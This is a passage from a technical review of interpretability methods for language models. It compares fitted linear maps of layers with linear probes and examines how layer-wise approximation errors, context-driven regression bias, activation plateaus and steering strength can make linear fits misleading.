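When they instead removed features that contributed only to the next token, that token changed in every prompt in these four cases, while the probe scores barely moved. They conclude that "knowing and saying" use separate circuits. That conclusion is too strong, because removing the features that both circuits shared lowered Gemma's toxicity score even further, to 36.5, and changed the next token in 38% of prompts. The method also selects features by what they contribute to, so some separation is expected, and the comparison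 has no control that removes the same number of other active features.

Palit and colleagues also predicted each probe's accuracy from structural features of its circuit, such as how concentrated the contributions were, with an R² of 0.84. The test may have been too easy, because although no combination of concept and layer appeared in both the training and test data, neighbouring layers for the same concept could be split between them. From the middle layers onwards, the circuits of neighbouring layers were about 90% alike.

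### Has anyone compared the two methods on one model?

A few studies use both linear maps and probes on the same model, but for other purposes. Yang and colleagues replaced the GELU activation with the identity in the MLP block just before the states they wanted to probe. They tested 18 concepts in Gemma 4 E2B, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. The measure of linearity rose for all 18, and probes transferred to new cases at least as well as before for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

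This fits the example, since removing the nonlinearity can remove products like ab that interfere with a probe for a. But the identity is not the best linear fit to GELU, just as the best slope for ReLU was 1/2 instead of 1 in the earlier example. Previous Gemma models used gated MLP blocks. If this one does too, the modified block still multiplies two functions of its input, so it isn't linear.

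*Task Matrices* (2025) compares fitted linear maps with linear probes as ways to adapt a model to a new task. The maps predict a fine-tuned model's final state from the original model's states. The paper compares the two methods' accuracy on the task, not what each reveals about a layer.

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested a cosine penalty that lowered linearity scores but made probes more accurate, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. They didn't examine what either measure missed.

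No study seems to have fitted linear maps and trained probes on the same layers to compare which computations they detect, so the case for linear fits over probes rests more on argument than on evidence. A model that does arithmetic or solves puzzles would suit such a test, because researchers know many of the intermediate quantities it might compute. They could rank its layers, without labels, by how badly a linear map predicts each layer's update. They could then check whether probes for carries or possible digits improve most at the layers with the worst fits. Repeating the ranking on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of it comes from the architecture.

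## When does a linear approximation mislead?

A linear map can fit a layer closely and still mislead a researcher about the model. Errors that seem negligible in one layer can build up over many, and a high overall score can hide a poor fit where accuracy matters most. The map may also make an effect of other tokens look like an effect of a token's own state, or become inaccurate when a researcher changes the activations to unusual values.

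### Good fits that don't add up

Suppose that for every layer, a linear map that uses only a token's current state explains 99% of the variance in its next state. If we replaced every layer with its map, no information could pass between tokens. The maps would combine into a single linear map of the token's initial state, so the final prediction would depend only on the current token and its position. The model would predict the same next word after "She poured the milk into the" and "He parked his car outside the". High scores for individual layers therefore don't imply that the whole model is linear. This argument doesn't apply to maps that replace only the MLP blocks, because attention still connects the tokens.

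To see what happens to the missing 1%, let e_ℓ be the error of the map for layer ℓ and J_m the Jacobian of layer m, including the skip connection. For small errors, the error in the final state of a model with L layers is

e_L + J_L e_{L−1} + J_L J_{L−1} e_{L−2} + …

Each layer stretches, shrinks or turns the errors it inherits. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives an upper limit for quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer digits and so adds a small error at every layer:

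size of final error ≤ Σ over ℓ of ε_ℓ × (1 + K_{ℓ+1}) × … × (1 + K_L)

Here ε_ℓ is the largest error that layer ℓ introduces on normal inputs, and K_m is the largest factor by which the altered layer m's update can magnify a difference between two inputs. The 1 comes from the skip connection. The same formula holds when linear maps replace the layers.

We assume that the signal's variance stays constant across 32 layers and that each layer adds an error with 1% of that variance. The table gives the variance of the final error as a multiple of the signal's variance.

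| Each layer multiplies the length of inherited errors by | Uncorrelated errors | Errors all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 21 | about 400 |

A linear approximation with a 99% score can lead to a final error of 5% or one larger than the signal, depending on how the later layers change the error.

Research on quantisation suggests that real layers can shrink or amplify the errors they receive. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found blocks of both kinds in several Qwen3 models. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B with a copy that had random weights. In the random copy, the error relative to the state grew as the layer number to the power 0.30, which makes it about 3.5 times as large at layer 64 as at layer 1. In the trained model, it stopped growing in the later layers. Training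 seems to make the model more tolerant of rounding errors. We can't assume it is equally tolerant of the errors of linear maps, because those errors contain whatever nonlinear computation the layer performed.

Linear approximations have performed worse in tests that replace several layers. When Salfati replaced the last layer of Mistral 7B with a linear map, perplexity rose by 1.71. Skipping only that layer's MLP block raised it by 3.05, and using the block's average output raised it by 4.51. But when Salfati replaced five layers in sequence, R² fell from 0.94 to 0.60 and perplexity rose by 151. The description of this test doesn't name the model. Errors accumulated across the layers, and the later layers were harder to approximate because their inputs differed from the normal ones.

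Fine-tuning can hide this problem. Balogh replaced twelve of GPT-2 Medium's MLP blocks at once, and also tried replacing them one at a time, training the rest of the model for 50 steps after each replacement. With this training, perplexity was at its original value after five replacements and 72% above it after twelve. Since such training also improves the unmodified model, the result doesn't show that the five replaced blocks were linear.

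A researcher can instead fit each map to the altered inputs it will receive, with the original network's output as the target. Several quantisation methods do this. Improving each layer's output doesn't necessarily improve the network's, and *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) examines the assumptions under which the approach guarantees that the final error won't increase. The approach also makes the matrices harder to interpret, because each one then combines a description of its layer with corrections for earlier errors.

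### A small part can matter most

If a residual stream has 100 features of equal variance, and a layer copies 99 of them and computes the last as a product of two others, a linear map can have an R² of 0.99 without predicting the last feature at all. The map then misses the layer's only computation, which could determine whether the model answers yes or no.

Salfati shows how misleading an R² score can be. He projected GPT-2's states in blocks 3 to 8 onto their highest-variance directions and discarded the rest. Projection is a linear map, so this is like replacing the state with a linear approximation with a known R².

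| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |

An approximation of GPT-2 that kept 99.9% of the variance still tripled perplexity. GPT-2 is an extreme case because most of its variance lies along one direction, which is driven by the first token of each text.

Directions also differ in how much they affect the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found up to a 70-fold difference in sensitivity between the directions they tested, measured by the change in the model's predictions. Salfati, by contrast, found roughly equal sensitivity across GPT-2's principal directions when he averaged over tokens. Measured sensitivity evidently depends on which directions one tests and how far one pushes along them,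 so approximation errors of the same size may affect the output by different amounts.

A linear map can also be almost perfect for 95% of tokens and wrong for the few for which the block matters most. At block 12 of GPT-2 Medium, Balogh's linear map raised the loss by at least 0.45 for one token in twenty. Those tokens alone add at least 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.0225 to the average loss. Replacing a middle block raises the average loss by about that much in total, so these tokens may account for nearly all of the increase.

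A researcher can detect a misleading approximation by breaking down the fit error by direction and by token, then checking which errors raise the model's loss. It also helps to replace the layer with its approximation and test the model on a task that depends on the computation the approximation may miss, since an average over ordinary text gives rare cases little weight.

### Context that the fit leaves out

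A linear fit can give the wrong answer about a layer that is perfectly linear. Let h be one coordinate of a token's state, and let attention add an amount u that it takes from other tokens:

h′ = h + u

Words in the same text resemble each other. If h is high when the current word is French, the surrounding words are probably French too, and u will tend to be high as well. Suppose that on ordinary text

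u = 0.5h + noise

where the noise is unrelated to h. A regression of h′ on h then finds a slope of 1.5. But if a researcher raises h by 1 in the running model and leaves the other tokens alone, u doesn't change and h′ rises by 1. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. More data won't remove it, and a good score won't reveal it. If h has a variance of 1 and the noise a variance of 0.25, R² is 0.90.

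The general formula shows where the extra part comes from. If c stands for the states of the other tokens and h′ = Bh + Cc, the fitted matrix is

W = B + C Cov(c, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

The Jacobian with respect to the token's own state is B. The other term is what the context usually adds when the token is in state h. Both matrices are correct, but W predicts the next state on ordinary text, while B predicts the effect of changing the token's current state.

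We saw earlier that least-squares fits and averaged Jacobians agree when the inputs are Gaussian. That result assumes the output depends only on h. If it also depends on other tokens, the fit and the averaged Jacobian can disagree, even for a linear layer with Gaussian inputs.

No one seems to have measured this bias directly in a language model. The closest evidence comes from Balogh, who split the inputs of GPT-2 Medium's MLP blocks into the token's embedding and everything the network had added since. The two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.35. The embedding had a length of about 3.1, and the added part grew to 9.7 by the last block. If the similarity was about the same there, the added part had a component of roughly −0.35 × 9.7 = −3.4 along the embedding's direction, enough to cancel the embedding. A regression on the embedding could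 therefore give a slope near zero, even though the skip connections pass the embedding on with a weight of one. However, the added part includes what earlier MLP blocks computed from the token itself, so only some of it is omitted context.

The same correlation may make attention look simpler than it is. Yom Din and colleagues replaced different components of GPT-2 with linear maps and found that replacing attention did less harm than replacing MLP blocks or normalisation. They suggest that replacing MLP blocks or normalisation "erodes" attention a few layers later, and that the model may gather most of the context in its early layers. Another possible reason is that a token's own state already predicts part of what attention would add, so the map gets the right result without using the other tokens.

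To expose the bias, a researcher can intervene on h while keeping the other tokens fixed, then compare the result with the map's prediction. Another way is to add u to the regression as a second input. In the example, the fit would then give h and u a coefficient of 1 each.

### Moving away from ordinary activations

Suppose a function returns −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, and ordinary text produces only inputs very close to −1 or 1, equally often. The best linear fit has a slope of about 1 and almost no error, while the derivative is 0 at every input in the data. If we move an input from −1 to −0.5, the line predicts −0.5, but the output stays at −1. If we move it to 3, the line predicts 3, but the output is 1. The derivative predicts no change in either case, which is right for the first move but wrong for the second, because the output jumps at zero.

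Language models can behave in a similar way. In *Interim research report*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated the last token's state near the start of GPT-2 small in random directions, without changing its length. The predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees, by which point the state had moved by more than two thirds of its length. Artificial states drawn from a normal distribution had no such plateau. The report also found that directions towards other real states have unusually strong effects, but this is less certain. After *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* tested a better baseline, Heimersheim now thinks that the original choice of baseline may explain much of this finding.

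In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the last token's state after the first layer and moved it in a straight line from its value in one prompt to its value in another. They used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts and OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The output typically stayed almost constant, changed abruptly and then levelled off, whereas it would have changed at a steady rate if the remaining layers were linear. The jump became sharper with model size and with training, while models with random weights responded almost linearly. Some pairs of similar prompts also gave nearly linear responses, and the researchers mention Gemma as an exception to the pattern.

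These stable regions are much larger than the regions in which a ReLU network is exactly linear. In Qwen2-0.5B, hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer switched sign along the path between two prompts, but the output jumped only once.

The plateaus seem to come from the MLP blocks. *Activation plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) repeated the interpolation in GPT-2 Large. Plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each layer the altered state passed through. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, whereas holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The Jacobians of the MLP blocks were largest at the edges. A Jacobian computed at an ordinary state therefore tends to describe the flat part, and it does not reveal a nearby edge.

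Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far the response departs from linearity when two directions are combined. They rotated states at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards one direction, another, or a mixture, and found the angle at which the change near the end of the model passed a threshold. They summarised the results with an exponent, which is 2 for a linear response if the two effects neither reinforce nor cancel each other. The median was 2.30 for 318 pairs of concept directions, such as gender and language, and 2.02 for random directions. Five other models also had exponents above 2 for concept directions. The departure is consistent but modest. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5% larger than a linear response would require. They interpret this as a sign that models suppress noise while preserving features, but acknowledge that plateaus may have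 other causes.

Inputs can be unrealistic even when their mean and covariance match those of real activations. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed real activations and Gaussian vectors matched in this way through the layers of three models. The real vectors usually became longer, while the artificial ones often became shorter. At the best layers, the change in length alone separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.965 in Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 in OLMo 3 7B. A linear map can't reproduce this difference, because the average squared length of Wh + b depends only on the mean and covariance of h.

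A linear approximation can mislead when it isn't fitted to real activations. *SINDER* (2024) approximated MLP blocks of the vision model DINOv2 by least squares on 100,000 random inputs, and the closed-form method of Belrose and Rigg assumes Gaussian inputs. In a language model, either approach might describe how a layer transforms vectors that it never receives in normal use.

### What steering adds

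Steering often moves activations a long way, so it tests linear predictions where they are most likely to fail. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that the probability of a target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering vector gets stronger. This curve alone doesn't show that a linear approximation of the layers has failed, because the softmax at the end of the model would produce such a curve even if every layer before it responded linearly.

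In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a fixed vector meant to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, correct or wrong. A linear response would shift the log-odds between two given answers by the same amount whatever their starting probabilities. The result therefore points to a nonlinear response, unless the vector favoured words that the model already tended to prefer.

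Linear steering can fail when a model's activations lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight-line steering with steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations, using questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" Only the curved path moved the answers smoothly through the concepts in order. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature in artificial data, using points on spheres of different sizes. Linear steering broke down once the radius fell below about 1.25, and stronger steering made it worse. The experiment shows that curvature can make linear steering fail, but it doesn't measure how curved a language model's activations are. The model in *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes the same decline as steering gets stronger.

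Finlayson and colleagues tested whether the best steering strength varies between tokens. They steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese by adding the difference between the average states for the two languages. On 10,000 tokens of web text, the best fixed strength made the model's top prediction Chinese in 74.8% of cases and clearly non-Chinese in 8.2%. Choosing the strength separately for each token, so that the state landed in the middle of the next stable region, raised the first figure to 77.9% and lowered the second to 6.6%. The improvement supports their picture of separate regions, but a single linear shift already produced most of the effect.

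*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) similarly found that, across 24 families of two-way concepts, steering worked where the model's output layer could decode the concept almost linearly from the state, and had no effect where the concept was present in another form. Linear predictions can therefore hold over a useful distance, but the researcher has to measure that distance by plotting the actual response against the size of the push.

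### When is a fit informative?

A claim about a whole model requires linear maps that work when used together, with each map receiving inputs altered by the earlier ones. Most fitting studies score each layer separately on unaltered inputs, though Balogh, Salfati, and Erdogan and colleagues replaced several layers or blocks at once.

A researcher needs to know which directions and tokens a linear map fits badly, and how those errors affect the model's predictions, before concluding that the map has captured everything important in a layer. Whipp reports scores for individual coordinates as well as perplexity, and Balogh reports the loss per token. Many other studies give only one total for each layer.

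The matrix describes what a layer does to a token's own state only if that state is the layer's only input, or if the fit accounts for the context. Fits to single MLP blocks meet this condition, but the whole-layer fits discussed so far generally don't, because they predict a token's next state from its current state alone.

The fitting data must also resemble the inputs on which the researcher will use the map. Most studies fit the map to real activations, and a few test it on a second kind of text. To predict an intervention's effect, the map must also be accurate for activation changes of the intended size. No study seems to have plotted the error of a least-squares layer map against distance from the fitting data.
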